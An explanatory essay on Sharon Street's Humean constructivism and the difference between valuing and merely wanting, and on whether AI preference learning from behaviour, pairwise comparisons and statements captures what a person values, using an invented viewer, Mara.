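# Valuing, Desiring and What AI Preference Learning Captures

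## What does Humean constructivism claim, and what does an AI learn when it learns preferences?

Humean constructivism is a theory in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what ethical claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. According to the theory, a person's reasons for acting follow from what that person values and the ordinary facts of the situation. The philosopher Sharon Street set it out in two papers, published in 2008 and 2010. Preference learning is a family of artificial intelligence techniques in which engineers collect data on what people choose, compare or say, and fit a model of what those people prefer. Companies use such models to pick the next video in an app and to shape a chatbot's answers.

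The difference between valuing and wanting connects Humean constructivism to AI preference learning. For Street, valuing something means judging that one has reason to pursue it, and people often want things they see no reason to pursue. The preference data engineers collect could come from either attitude.

### Reasons and the judgements behind them

The word "reason" has two uses that are easy to confuse. The reason why a driver braked late may be that he had slept only four hours, which caused the delay but did not count in favour of it. The child on the crossing was a reason for him to brake, because her presence counted in favour of braking. Philosophers call a consideration that counts in favour of an action a normative reason. *Reasons and Oughts* (Metz 2018) bases its whole account on this relation of favouring and disfavouring, and most of the debate around Street relies on something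 like it.

Realists and constructivists disagree about what makes it true that one thing counts in favour of another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains the disagreement using Street's secular version of a puzzle from Plato's *Euthyphro*. In the dialogue, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Street asks whether we take certain features of the world to be reasons because they are reasons, or whether they are reasons because we take them to be. Realists give the first answer and constructivists the second.

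Street's own answer is more exact than "because we take them to be". In the 2008 formulation, which Guardo quotes in full in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, the fact that X is a reason for a person, A, to do Y consists in the fact that the judgement to that effect "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons". Thinking that something is a reason is therefore not enough to make it one, because the thought has to survive a check against everything else the person thinks about reasons.

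Earlier constructivists tried to explain only some normative truths. John Rawls derived principles of justice from what free and equal citizens would agree to, and T. M. Scanlon derived right and wrong from principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Both took some reasons as given and built others from them. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, argues that there is also a constructivist view of normative truth as such. On that view, no reasons can be taken as given, so the test of a normative judgment has to be purely formal, based on consistency and what follows from what.

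The best worked-out part of the check concerns means and ends. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, reconstructs it from Street's example of a trip to Rome. Suppose someone judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that a plane is the only way to do it, and that she has no reason at all to board a plane. Street thinks nobody can hold these three judgements at once in full awareness. Someone who seemed to would not really be judging that she had conclusive reason to go to Rome. Street then considers a traveller who doesn't know that the plane is the only way. By her own lights she still has a reason to board, because this follows from the standard she has set herself and the facts about transport. For Street, to be a reason is to survive scrutiny by one's own lights, so the traveller has a reason to board even though she hasn't noticed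 it.

This leaves room, sometimes a lot of it, for people to be wrong about their own reasons. Mitchell (2023) counts this among the view's strengths in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, a doctoral thesis defending it. A theory on which nobody could be wrong about their reasons would be a poor one.

The Rome pattern alone can't settle conflicts between judgements. *Applications in Metaethics* describes Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and also conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Applied mechanically, the pattern would give her conclusive reason both to eat the chili and to leave it. Street gives priority to the judgement that is more deeply Beth's, presumably the one about a long life. Depth depends on how strongly Beth holds a judgement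 and how close it is to the centre of her whole web of judgements.

According to *Applications in Metaethics*, this remedy assumes that the depth of a value settles the matter, which is a substantive assumption the theory was meant to do without. Street replies that the question was about this agent's reasons, and that an agent is, in an important sense, identified with what she values most strongly and centrally. But the claim that a person's identity fixes her reasons is itself a claim about reasons. The handout raises a similar objection about the Rome case. If Anna judges that Ben has conclusive reason to get to Rome, then by Anna's lights Ben has a reason to board the plane, but it doesn't follow that Ben has one. So the step from "by her own lights" to "she has a reason" must draw on more than the meaning of the words, even when she is judging her own reasons. This seems right. It doesn't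 show that the step is false, and the handout doesn't claim that it does, but it means that anyone who applies Street's theory has already accepted that a person's own standpoint has authority over what that person has reason to do.

### Why "Humean"

David Hume held that reason can work out the means to our ends but cannot tell us which ends are worth having. Street's constructivism keeps this division. Scrutiny can show people where their values conflict and what follows from them, but the content of their reasons depends on the evaluative starting points they happen to have, through upbringing, temperament and luck. Two people who start far enough apart can both reason perfectly and end up with different reasons. The stock example is an ideally coherent Caligula, who values torturing others above everything else and makes no mistake in reasoning. On the Humean view, he has no reason to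 stop. Kantian constructivists deny that this could happen. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value herself under some description, such as music teacher or friend, and that this commits her to valuing humanity in herself and in everyone else (her position is set out in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*). If she is right, scrutiny would lead to the same moral reasons from any starting point, including Caligula's. Critics consider the Caligula result a serious problem for the Humean view. Street finds it less alarming and compares moral commitment with love, which is contingent but still grips us. The current edition of *Constructivism in Metaethics* records Michael Bratman's reply that the force with which love drives people is different from its authority over them.

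### What goes in decides what comes out

On the Kantian version, a person's starting point matters less, since the procedure is meant to correct a bad one. The Humean version has no such safeguard. Mitchell describes a person's evaluations as the raw materials from which, with the relevant non-normative facts, the person's reasons are made. The whole set of these valuings is the person's evaluative standpoint. Because the Humean procedure adds no ends of its own, only attitudes in the standpoint can generate reasons.

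Constructivists don't have a fully settled account of which attitudes count. Street's early papers equate valuing something with judging, or taking, oneself to have reason to promote it, and *Applications in Metaethics* calls the equation controversial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the same theory gives beliefs and desires as examples of the attitudes a person starts out with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Street herself uses "valuing" in work from 2016 as a term of art for a wide range of attitudes and experiential states. The same entry objects that "desire" in a neighbouring Humean theory can mean either an evaluation or a bare psychological fact, and says that Humean constructivism can't advance until someone resolves the ambiguity.

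Mitchell's thesis unintentionally shows how much a person's reasons depend on which evaluations go into the construction. He proposes using only the evaluations a person holds during "peak experiences", such as watching the sun rise from the top of Kilimanjaro and feeling a boundless love for every conscious creature. Such experiences may not make people wiser, but restricting the input to them changes the result even though the formal procedure stays the same. A spiteful man who has had one such experience would have different reasons than if all his evaluations were used.

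A more everyday case will do as well. Mara, who is invented, watches short videos most nights, though she judges that she has reason to read and to sleep. Suppose for now that she doesn't regard the pull of the next video as any reason to watch it. She feels the pull, and that is all. (Telling a judgement of this sort from a strong want is harder than it sounds, and needs its own discussion.)

The construction could take only her judgements as input. If she judges that she has conclusive reason to be asleep by midnight, and leaving the phone in the kitchen is the only thing that would get her to sleep by then, given how she is, then by the Rome pattern she has a reason to leave it there, even if the idea has never occurred to her. If the construction also takes her wants as input, the urge to keep watching becomes part of her standpoint. A phone within reach serves that urge, so she has a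 reason to keep the phone by the bed. The two reasons must then be weighed, and here Street's measure of depth becomes ambiguous. Strength is half of that measure. When the input is only judgements, strength means how firmly she holds them. Once urges are included, it could easily come to mean how strongly they motivate her, and at one in the morning the urge to keep watching might outweigh her judgement about sleep.

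Neither Mara nor her phone changed between the two runs. To use Street's theory to work out what Mara has reason to do, we must first say which of her attitudes count. Street's official answer is that only her judgements do.

### What preference learning takes in

AI researchers have mostly started from preferences, which seem measurable, whereas "human values" is a vague phrase. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a preference-based approach dominates both the theory and the practice of AI alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act according to people's values. Much of this approach comes from economics, where a "revealed preference" is one inferred from what someone chooses.

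The data come in roughly three kinds. The first is behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program takes a record of what a person did and, on the assumption that the person was pursuing something more or less successfully, infers a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to situations and actions in a way that makes sense of the behaviour. Recommender systems rest on a similar idea. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many papers in that field treat the task as showing people the items they are most likely to engage with, presuming that these are the items they find most rewarding. An app would have a record of what Mara watched, for how long, and what she swiped away.

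Pairwise comparisons are the standard data for training chatbots. A person sees two answers to the same request and marks one as better. Engineers use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number, higher for the kind of answer people picked. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, describes the effect as guiding the system toward responses that the annotators deem preferable. If Mara asks a chatbot what to do with her evenings and gets two replies side by side, her click on one of them is a comparison.

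Then there are statements. Mara might write on a settings page that she would like to read more, or say so in conversation. Researchers have built methods that learn from reward functions that people spell out explicitly and from ordinary sentences. (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put direct comparisons under the heading of stated preferences as well, but clicking on the better of two answers is a different act from saying what one cares about, and the two can come apart.)

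Researchers often model all these different acts in the same way. They assume that each option has a hidden score and that people tend to favour the option with the higher score, with some random error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how one such model, first applied to actions, now also covers comparisons, stated reward functions and utterances. Using one model lets researchers pool different kinds of evidence. But if an engineer pools Mara's data this way, a late-night swipe and a sentence she thought about for ten minutes both count as noisy readings of one quantity, and the model doesn't separate an urge from a judgement unless someone adds further structure.

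Researchers also disagree about what the quantity is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that the meaning of "reward" shifts. Sometimes it means how desirable a state is in itself, and sometimes how useful that state is for reaching another. Elsewhere it means a biological signal that drives learning, or merely a marker for a goal.

### Three things a preference can be

The confusion starts with the word "preference", which mathematically means only an ordering of two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this ordering has at least three interpretations: a disposition to choose one option over the other, a greater liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered.

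For many choices the three senses of "prefer" agree, so nobody needs to ask which is meant, but for Mara they differ. If she is offered a video or a chapter of her novel at eleven at night, she will take the video, so she prefers the video in the sense of being disposed to choose it. If preferring means judging better all things considered, she prefers the chapter to the video, and sleep to both. If it means liking, she could prefer either. She may enjoy the videos a great deal, or she may enjoy only the first few, while the novel absorbs her whenever she gets past the first page. The sentence "Mara prefers videos to books" is therefore true, false or undecided depending on which sense the speaker has in mind.

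The judgement reading is the closest to Street's valuing, but the two aren't the same. For Street, to value something is to judge that there is reason to pursue it, and a person can value many things at once. An all-things-considered preference is the verdict a person reaches after weighing those reasons. Mara sees reason to read and reason to sleep. On a night when she judges sleep the better choice, a record of her preference contains only "sleep over novel" and omits that she values reading.

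This is close to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main complaint. They hold that people construct preferences out of reasons and values. A person first evaluates the options under several separate concepts (how restful, how absorbing), then weighs those evaluations against one another where possible, and then decides. The person's values belong to the first stage, and the choice comes out of the last. They argue that someone who has only the choices is unlikely to predict how the person's preferences would extend to new options in ways the person would endorse. That worry seems fair in Mara's case. From her viewing record alone, one might well guess that she would welcome a feature that starts the next video automatically, but it might make her furious.

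Their scheme doesn't settle her case, though, because they use "reasons" more broadly than Street does. On their account, an intrinsic desire, such as the desire to avoid pain, can be a reason, as can evaluative judgements and acts of will. So a designer who followed the scheme would still face the constructivist's question about inputs, and would have to decide whether Mara's preferences should be built partly from the pull of the next video.

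The answer matters even to people who aren't constructivists. A realist thinks Mara could be quite wrong about what is worth doing, but may still want a tool that serves her to start from what she thinks is worth doing. The answer matters more to a Humean constructivist, because an error about what Mara values can lead directly to an error about what she has reason to do.

Suppose a company trains a system on everything it has from Mara: months of viewing history, her clicks on one chatbot reply over another, and the line on the settings page about wanting to read more. The system predicts very well which video will keep her watching. Has it learned what she values?

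## How does valuing something differ from merely wanting it?

On some evenings Mara does pick up the novel. Her judgement that reading is worth her time moves her then, just as the pull of the next video moves her on other nights. So the difference between valuing and wanting can't be that only one of them leads to action, and Street never supposed that it was. She holds, as *Applications in Metaethics* reports, that judgements about reasons are "by their nature motivating", and this is why she refuses to class them as beliefs. Someone can believe that the last train leaves at 11.40 and not care in the least. On Street's view she can't judge that she has reason to catch that train and feel no inclination at all to go. (The handout thinks Street would do better to call such judgements an unusual kind of belief. Otherwise she has to deny either that they can amount to knowledge or that knowledge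 involves belief.)

A stronger desire can outweigh an inclination, though. Mitchell-Yellin (2015), in *Aligning with the Good*, finds a similar view in the philosopher Gary Watson, for whom what a person judges worthwhile necessarily overlaps with what motivates her. Mitchell-Yellin adds that she may be motivated only to respect or protect the thing, not to pursue it. A weak motive is therefore enough, and Mara can have one while watching videos at one in the morning. She also needn't be thinking about sleep to value it, provided "judgement" means a standing disposition rather than a passing act of mind.

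What separates the two attitudes, for Street, is how much else a person has to accept in order to have them.

### What a judgement commits a person to

Street's traveller judges that she must get to Rome at once and knows that flying is the only way. She therefore can't judge, in full awareness, that she has no reason at all to fly. Street means that holding both judgements is impossible, rather than irrational or wrong. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) quotes her comparison with a "parent" who has no children. Such a person isn't a parent at all, so she can't be a bad one. Similarly, someone who says she must be in Rome tonight but sees no reason at all to board the plane hasn't actually judged that she must go, and is perhaps only daydreaming about Rome.

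Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, identifies two more constraints of this sort in Street's 2008 paper. Nobody can judge, at the same time and in full awareness, that a consideration both is and isn't a reason for doing something. And someone who holds that only facts of a certain kind count as reasons for an action can't also count a fact she recognises as being of another kind. For example, a juror who thinks that only the evidence heard in court bears on the verdict can't take a rumour she heard on the bus as a reason to convict. The rumour may well sway her without her counting it as a reason.

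Wanting has no such rules. People want to eat the cake and also want not to, and both wants are real. They also want ends without wanting the means. In the Center for Practical Bioethics' *Case Study*, a teaching example from medical ethics, a physician tells a patient named Jorge that the infection in his legs will probably spread and could kill him, and that amputating both legs below the knee is the only sure way to prevent this. Jorge cries out that he doesn't want to die, and then begs her not to take his legs.

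There is nothing wrong with Jorge's two cries as reports of what he wants. He wants to live and doesn't want the operation, and even if he fully understands that he needs the operation to live, nobody would conclude that he doesn't really want to live. Now suppose he judges that he has conclusive reason to stay alive. If he accepts what the physician tells him, he can't also judge that there is no reason at all to have the operation. He could doubt her, or decide that his reason to stay alive isn't conclusive if it means living without legs, which may be what he means when he says he can't live without them. Or he could accept that he has reason to have the operation and still dread it. He would then sign the consent form without wanting the operation in any ordinary sense, although on Street's view his judgement must incline him at least a little towards signing.

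Because valuing involves these commitments, people who value things can make mistakes by their own standards. Greif retells Street's thought experiment about a simple organism with one conscious value, its own survival. The organism comes across a plant that it doesn't know is poisonous. Given what it values, it has a reason to leave the plant alone, and eating it would be a mistake. A second organism values only its own death, so it has a reason to eat the same plant. A third organism, which isn't in Street's paper, merely feels drawn to plants of that colour. It eats the plant and dies, but it has made no mistake by its own standards, because it never took anything to be a reason for or against eating.

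The Rome pattern can serve as a practical test for telling values from desires in only a narrow range of cases. It applies only when a reason is conclusive and the person knows that only one means is available. Most of what people value gives them a reason that is far from conclusive, and they can usually pursue it in several ways. Mara can value reading and see no reason to join the book club on Thursdays, since she could just as well read at home. *Applications in Metaethics* also raises a possible exception within that range. If there are overwhelming reasons against every alternative to an action, a person might have conclusive reason to take it even though nothing counts in its favour. The handout treats this as a detail, and it does look fixable.

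Conflicts between judgements are harder for Street. She gives priority to the judgement the person holds more strongly and more centrally. Greif objects that this rule, unlike the rule about means, isn't part of what valuing is. His example is Joe, who values both long-term health and the enjoyment of smoking but can't have both. Health matters more to Joe, but suppose he starts from the value he places on smoking and infers that he doesn't need to live longer. Greif says Joe is then valuing badly but still valuing. That seems right, and it strengthens the worry that Street's priority rule brings in a substantive assumption.

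One step in Greif's argument, though, shows how easily a want can be mistaken for a value. Greif writes that since Joe continues to smoke, he clearly continues to base his decision on valuing something. This is true of Joe, because Greif has stipulated that he values smoking, but it doesn't follow from the fact that he smokes. Another man could smoke twenty cigarettes a day while judging that he has no reason to. However strong his craving, Street's priority rule would have no conflict to settle, because his only relevant judgement is the one about his health.

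### Wanting with no reason in view

In "Free Agency" (1975), Watson imagines two people like this second smoker. One is a mother who feels a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. The other is a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his racket into his opponent's face. The mother sees no value in drowning the child, not even a little that is outweighed by the reasons against it. The strength of a desire is therefore a poor guide to how much someone values its object, because a person can intensely desire something without valuing it at all.

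The mother doesn't act on her urge, and it passes. The unwilling addict in Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper does act on his. He hates his addiction and struggles against it, but he takes the drug anyway. He desires both to take the drug and not to take it, and he wants the second desire to be the one that moves him. So a person can act on a desire every time and still disown it. Frankfurt contrasts the unwilling addict with a willing one, who might take the same drug at the same times but is content with his addiction and would not want to lose it.

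Frankfurt describes the disowning in terms of which desire the addict wants to act on, whereas Street would ask what the addict judges he has reason to do. Usually the two go together, but they can separate. A surgeon might think that her ambition points her towards things that are well worth doing and still wish, for the sake of some peace, that she were rid of it. (Philosophers disagree about which description captures valuing itself, and some analyse valuing as a kind of desire or as a policy.)

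Warren Quinn (1993) describes a man who is disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off, but not in order to hear music or the news, or to break the silence. His disposition explains what he does, but it doesn't make turning on radios seem sensible, even to him. Frankfurt's addict may at least expect some pleasure or relief from the drug, while the radio man sees nothing good in a playing radio. One might object that a mere disposition like his doesn't count as a desire. Whether more ordinary desires give people reasons without any judgement behind them is a separate dispute.

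Mara's evenings include urges, cravings and habits. An urge like the mother's comes suddenly, and a person can often wait for it to pass. An unsatisfied craving comes back, and it can shape a person's plans, as when the addict finds the money and phones the dealer. A habit may involve no felt wanting. Mara sometimes opens the app while she waits for the kettle, before she has wanted anything, and then she resembles the man with the radios. At one in the morning she is more like the addict, on a smaller scale. Habits can also serve what people value. Mara locks the front door every night just as absently, but she could give a good reason for it if asked.

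A person can also be in a state between a bare pull and a judgement. *Applications in Metaethics* explains that Street's "evaluative attitudes" include desires, normative judgements and unreflective tendencies to experience something as counting in favour of an action. The next video might strike Mara this way, as worth seeing, even though she would deny that it was after a moment's thought. Similarly, in an optical illusion, one line can still look longer than another after the viewer has measured both and found them equal. If Street's theory covers only judgements, an impression that Mara rejects on reflection isn't part of the standpoint from which her reasons follow.

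Most wants are unlike the addict's, and it would be odd to treat every desire without a judgement behind it as alien to the person who has it. The philosopher James Lenman opens an essay by saying that he fancies a walk this afternoon, and so he is going for one. Someone who fancies a walk needn't have formed any view about her reasons for walking, and she doesn't object to having the wish. That would make it a mere desire but not a disowned one. Lenman thinks that value ultimately rests on desire, but by this he means evaluation that a person's ideals have already informed, not "raw, brute desire". His view is therefore closer to Street's than the word "desire" suggests.

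On Street's account, a want can also become a reason if the person judges that it is one. Mitchell-Yellin's example is his desire to dance, which is a reason for him to go to a dance party if his judgement that it is a reason survives scrutiny. If he also judges that dancing is worthless, the first judgement won't survive unless, on reflection, he gives up the second instead. Street's account therefore doesn't require Mara to treat every video as a lapse. If she thinks that wanting to watch a few videos after a hard day is reason enough to watch them, and the rest of what she values doesn't count against that judgement, she has a reason to watch them. At one in the morning she still wants to watch another, but she no longer thinks that wanting to is a reason.

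### Thinking well of something

People can also mistake approval for valuing. Mitchell-Yellin judges that an ascetic life of meditation on a mountaintop is worthwhile, but it isn't for him. There are more worthwhile pursuits than anyone could fit into one life, so people must judge many things valuable that they don't value. He explains the difference using Samuel Scheffler's account, in which valuing something involves four tendencies: judging it valuable, having emotions that are attuned to how it fares, seeing oneself as having reason to feel those emotions, and having certain motivations. Mitchell-Yellin has only the first towards the ascetic life. He isn't drawn to it, isn't particularly sad that he will never live it, and doesn't think he should be sad.

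Street's definition blurs this distinction. According to *Applications in Metaethics*, she equates valuing something both with judging it valuable and with judging that one has reason to promote it. Someone can judge the mountaintop valuable without judging that they have reason to promote it. Her theory needs the judgment about reasons, because it is meant to work out what a particular person has reason to do.

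Elizabeth Anderson's account of valuing also gives emotions a large part. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she holds that valuing something takes more than a warm feeling towards it. Parents who value their children feel proud when the children achieve something and alarmed when they are in danger. The same attitude produces different emotions depending on what is happening to the child. A craving seems to produce a much narrower range of emotions. The addict is restless without the drug and relieved when he has it, but he needn't care what happens to it for its own sake.

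So Mara may say that reading is a good thing without valuing it, just as some people say that opera is a good thing but never go. If she does value reading, we would expect her to have feelings about it too. She might be proud of finishing a long novel, or sad to hear that the branch library is closing.

### How to recognise a valuing

Nobody can observe Mara's judgements directly, so we have to infer what she values from signs such as her emotions. Street's argument about Rome suggests another sign, her acceptance of the means. Suppose a friend points out to Mara, on a calm Sunday afternoon, that leaving the phone in the kitchen is the only thing that has ever got her to sleep on time. If Mara agrees that this is a reason to leave it there, she is treating sleep as something she has reason to get, even if she then forgets or doesn't manage it. If she understands the connection but sees no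 reason at all to move the phone, then her talk of needing to sleep by midnight was probably no more than a wish. The friend raises this on a calm afternoon because Street's claim holds only for someone who is fully aware of all the relevant judgements, and few people are at one in the morning.

Someone can take the means to an end without accepting them, as an addict may when he finds ingenious ways to get his drug. Mara might pay for a faster connection or turn on autoplay, and a craving could explain either. It would be evidence of valuing if she still thought autoplay was a good idea when the craving was absent. If she turns it off again every morning, she apparently doesn't think so.

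Regret after lapses is a third sign of valuing something. Someone who judges that she had reason to do one thing but did another has something to regret, whereas someone who merely failed to get what she wanted may only be disappointed. The two feelings are hard to tell apart in practice, and regret has other sources. After a late night, tiredness alone would make Mara wish she had gone to bed. Her regret about not reading is better evidence, because skipping it has no physical effect the next morning. Suppose her phone's battery dies at nine and she spends the evening with the novel. She may be irritable for the first half hour, but if she never looks back and thinks she should have been watching videos, then she only regrets the evenings when she didn't read. That pattern is better evidence of what she values than how strong her regret is on any one morning.

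Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) suggested another sign of valuing in a paper on whether people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things. A person who values something would see it as a loss if she stopped caring about it. She needn't mind losing a mere desire, and might be glad to. Two imaginary pills illustrate the difference in Mara's case. The first would remove the pull of the videos, and she would probably take it with some relief, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict would take a pill that removed his craving. The second would remove her interest in books. It would make her evenings easier, since she would no longer be failing at anything, but if she values reading she would still refuse it. This seems the most useful of the signs for cases like hers, because it doesn't depend on which attitude is stronger or which one she usually acts on.

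Wanting to keep a desire is an imperfect sign of valuing its object. A woman whose husband has left her may wish she could stop loving him even though she still values him, which is why it hurts. Someone else might be sorry to lose his taste for chocolate, but it isn't obvious whether he values chocolate, values enjoying things, or just likes having the appetite. Signs like this are evidence that a person judges he has reason to care about something, but they are not the judgement itself.

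They also apply to attitudes, not activities, which complicates Mara's case. Suppose her sister sends her some of the videos and they laugh about them on the phone at weekends. Mara might then hesitate over the first pill, because she would see it as a loss to stop caring about what her sister finds funny, though she would be glad never to feel the urge to watch at one in the morning again. Her watching comes partly from something she values and partly from a desire she disowns, sometimes within the same ten minutes.

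## What kind of mental state is valuing?

Mara regrets the evenings when she doesn't read, and she would refuse a pill that ended her interest in books. These are signs that she values reading, but philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state that is. It could be a belief, a desire about her own desires, or a policy she has adopted. Some philosophers think that valuing something consists only in showing enough of these signs.

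The disagreement hardly matters when all the signs of valuing are present. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, describe a man named Barak who loses nearly all of them. He used to work through tensions with his partner Abby, feel for her when things went badly, and give her needs special weight in his decisions. Then his job wore him down, he lost touch with his closest friends, his health got worse, and he became seriously depressed. Now he forgets what Abby needs, her good and bad news hardly affects him, and he doesn't have the strength to sort out a quarrel. If someone asks him whether he values the partnership, he sincerely says that he does.

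Mara's actions mostly don't match her judgment. Barak does and feels very little, but his opinion of the partnership hasn't changed. An account of valuing has to address both cases.

### Believing that one has a reason

Michael Smith's analysis is the closest to Street's. In a 1992 paper, which Jahn and Beck quote, he wrote that "valuing is believing valuable", and explained believing valuable as believing that we have normative reason. Street won't call valuing a belief, because a person can hold a belief without being moved by it. Smith therefore has to explain why people are usually moved by their beliefs about what is valuable.

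Smith had worked on this problem three years earlier in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with Lewis and Johnston. He begins with three claims that each seem plausible: moral judgements express beliefs, anyone who makes a moral judgement has at least some motive to act on it, and motives consist partly of desires. Together they imply that the belief a moral judgement expresses necessarily brings a desire with it, although believing something and wanting something seem quite separate.

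Smith defends the claim about motives by looking at deliberation in general. People deliberate in order to do what comes out best. If someone could finish deliberating and coherently think "yes, that one is desirable, but so what?", deliberation would never get anybody to act. A separate desire to do whatever is desirable would not close this gap. People act as they do because they deliberate, so that desire would need its own link to deliberation, presumably through a further judgement that it is desirable to do what is desirable, and the same question would arise about that judgement. Smith concludes that the link between judging something desirable and wanting it must already hold in the normal case.

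The link between valuing something and being motivated to pursue it can fail in abnormal cases. Smith quotes Michael Stocker on people who are exhausted, ill, apathetic or in despair, and who may see "all the good to be won or saved" while lacking the will or strength to pursue it. Barak seems to be in this state. Smith holds that someone who judges an option desirable either has a motive to take it or is irrational. Stocker had rejected this, arguing that despair isn't always irrational. Smith replies that even if the despair itself isn't irrational, its interference with motivation is a failure of rationality, since nothing of the kind would interfere with a perfectly rational person. Calling a man with depression "irrational" in this sense means little more than it would if he were too tired to draw an obvious inference, though the word sounds harsh. On Smith's analysis, Barak can therefore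 value his partnership without being moved to look after it.

Street can't fully agree. She holds that a judgement about reasons always brings some motivation, so if depression had removed all of Barak's, his sincere words would no longer express such a judgement. She could still point out that he has lost almost all of his motivation, but not all of it.

People who have never cared pose a harder problem for Smith than people who have stopped caring. He discusses Philippa Foot's example of an etiquette rule that a letter written in the third person should be answered in the third person. Someone can know this rule and have no wish to follow it without seeming irrational. Smith grants that recognising a norm is different from embracing it. He could say that the letter-writer has a belief about etiquette but none about her own reasons. That seems right, but it makes the relevant belief hard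 to detect, because people use "should" for both. If Mara types that she should be asleep by midnight, she may be stating a judgement about her reasons or repeating health advice she never embraced.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) revisits a related question, which is what makes intrinsic desires (roughly, desires for things for their own sake) open to reasoned criticism. He now thinks the answer in his book *The Moral Problem* was wrong, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. This bears more on what would make a belief about reasons true than on whether valuing is a belief.

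### Wanting to want

David Lewis, who took part in the same symposium, wanted to define value in terms of valuing. According to the summary of his *Dispositional theories of value* (2009), a reprint of his contribution, values are exactly those things that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. This definition would be circular if valuing something meant believing it is valuable. Lewis therefore needs an attitude that he can describe without mentioning value, and he proposes desiring to desire.

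The proposal draws on Frankfurt, whose unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want to want it. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) gives Frankfurt's full conditions for a desire to be a person's own. She must want to have the desire and want it to lead her to act. She must also be satisfied with this higher-order desire, which means she has no aversion to it at a still higher level. Without the last condition, one could keep asking whether she wants to want to want it. Lewis's analysis fits Mara well, since she would gladly lose the pull of the videos but not her interest in books.

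Lewis's account fits other people badly. Imagine a man who would like to enjoy opera because his wife goes every month and he misses her company. He wants to want to go, he would be happy to act on the desire if he had it, and he has no misgivings about this. Yet he doesn't seem to value opera. He values his marriage, and a taste for opera would be useful to him. Lewis could require that the man want the desire for the sake of opera itself, but it is hard to explain what that means without using the notion of value.

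Desires about desires can also rest on beliefs. A commenter on *wanting to want*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a man who wishes he weren't gay. The commenter suggests that the man probably has no real second-order desire about his sexuality, but wants to do the right thing and mistakenly believes that being gay is wrong, so his inner conflict would disappear if he knew better. If so, his wish depends on that belief, and Smith could say that we should have been looking at the belief all along.

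People also don't always side with the higher-order desire when they judge what somebody is really like. In a December 2024 post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Joshua Knobe describes cases in which a woman rejects one of her own desires. When that desire is to do something good, people tend to think it belongs to her true self. Knobe connects this with a wider habit of finding the essence of a thing in whatever is good about it. For example, readers of a rambling paper with one valuable idea tend to see that idea as the essence of the paper. Lewis could accept the finding, because a true self isn't the same as a set of values. But anyone trying to work out which of Mara's desires she really endorses could easily pick the ones they themselves approve of.

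Gilbert Harman's analysis is vaguer than Lewis's. As Jahn and Beck quote him, he holds that valuing is "a particular kind of desiring" and adds that he can't say more about which kind. His analysis has an advantage over Lewis's, because a woman can value her garden without ever having had a desire about her desires. But until someone specifies the kind, we can't use Harman's analysis to settle any disputed case. One candidate comes from Chris Heathwood, who in 2019 distinguished between a disposition to try to get something and genuine attraction to it, which involves something like enthusiasm. Heathwood drew the distinction for a theory of well-being, and Jahn and Beck consider extending it to valuing. This would exclude the times when Mara opens the app by habit while the kettle boils. It might not exclude the times when she is watching at one in the morning, when she may be quite enthusiastic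 about the next video.

### Deciding what will count

Michael Bratman thinks valuing requires two states. In his 2007 definition, which Jahn and Beck quote, a person values something when she desires it and has a policy of treating that desire, when she deliberates, as giving her an end that justifies action. A policy is a standing intention, such as the intention never to lend money to friends. Suppose two women equally want to get even with the same former boss. One lets this desire count when she chooses her next job, and the other has resolved not to. On Bratman's analysis, only the first woman values getting even.

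Policies can settle what a person stands for when several options are worthwhile, which judgements often can't do. Bratman uses this in a 2012 challenge to Street, which Mitchell-Yellin reports and tries to answer. It borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between staying with his sick mother and leaving to join the Free French. He decides to fight. He needn't think that someone else in his position who stayed at home would be making a mistake, and he needn't hope that others will come to agree with him. A judgement that something is worthwhile, by contrast, seems to imply that it is correct for everybody. Love works like the young man's decision. Parents don't think strangers are wrong not to love their children, but because they themselves love their children, they think it worth playing with Lego and see reason to get up early to be with the children before school.

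Such commitments shape how people deliberate. Street, however, holds that a person's reasons are constructed from that person's own judgements. If the commitments and the judgements don't match, a constructivist has to say which of them determines the person's reasons. Bratman calls this the problem of alignment. The young man may have had equally good reasons for either course until he committed himself, and Street needs to say whether the commitment gave him a reason that his judgements had not given him.

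Mitchell-Yellin replies that judgements about worth place fewer demands on other people than Bratman supposes. His own judgement that a life of meditation is worthwhile commits him to respecting that life and to objecting if someone outlaws it, but not to thinking that anyone should live it. The young man expects the same respect for his choice, and would plead his case if his family protested. The judgement does imply that people who consider the matter shouldn't think meditation worthless, but it doesn't require them to meditate. Mitchell-Yellin then suggests building reasons only from judgements about worth that are part of the person's actually valuing something, which also involves emotions and motives. Street's procedure would still start from judgements about value, so it wouldn't have to derive reasons from bare facts about the will.

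This deals with the worry about other people, but it seems to me to help less with the young man's own reasons. He loves his mother and he cares about the resistance, so his judgements in favour of both would pass Mitchell-Yellin's filter but still leave him torn. Perhaps, having decided, he now also judges that he has more reason to go. But then the judgement followed the decision, which is close to Bratman's point.

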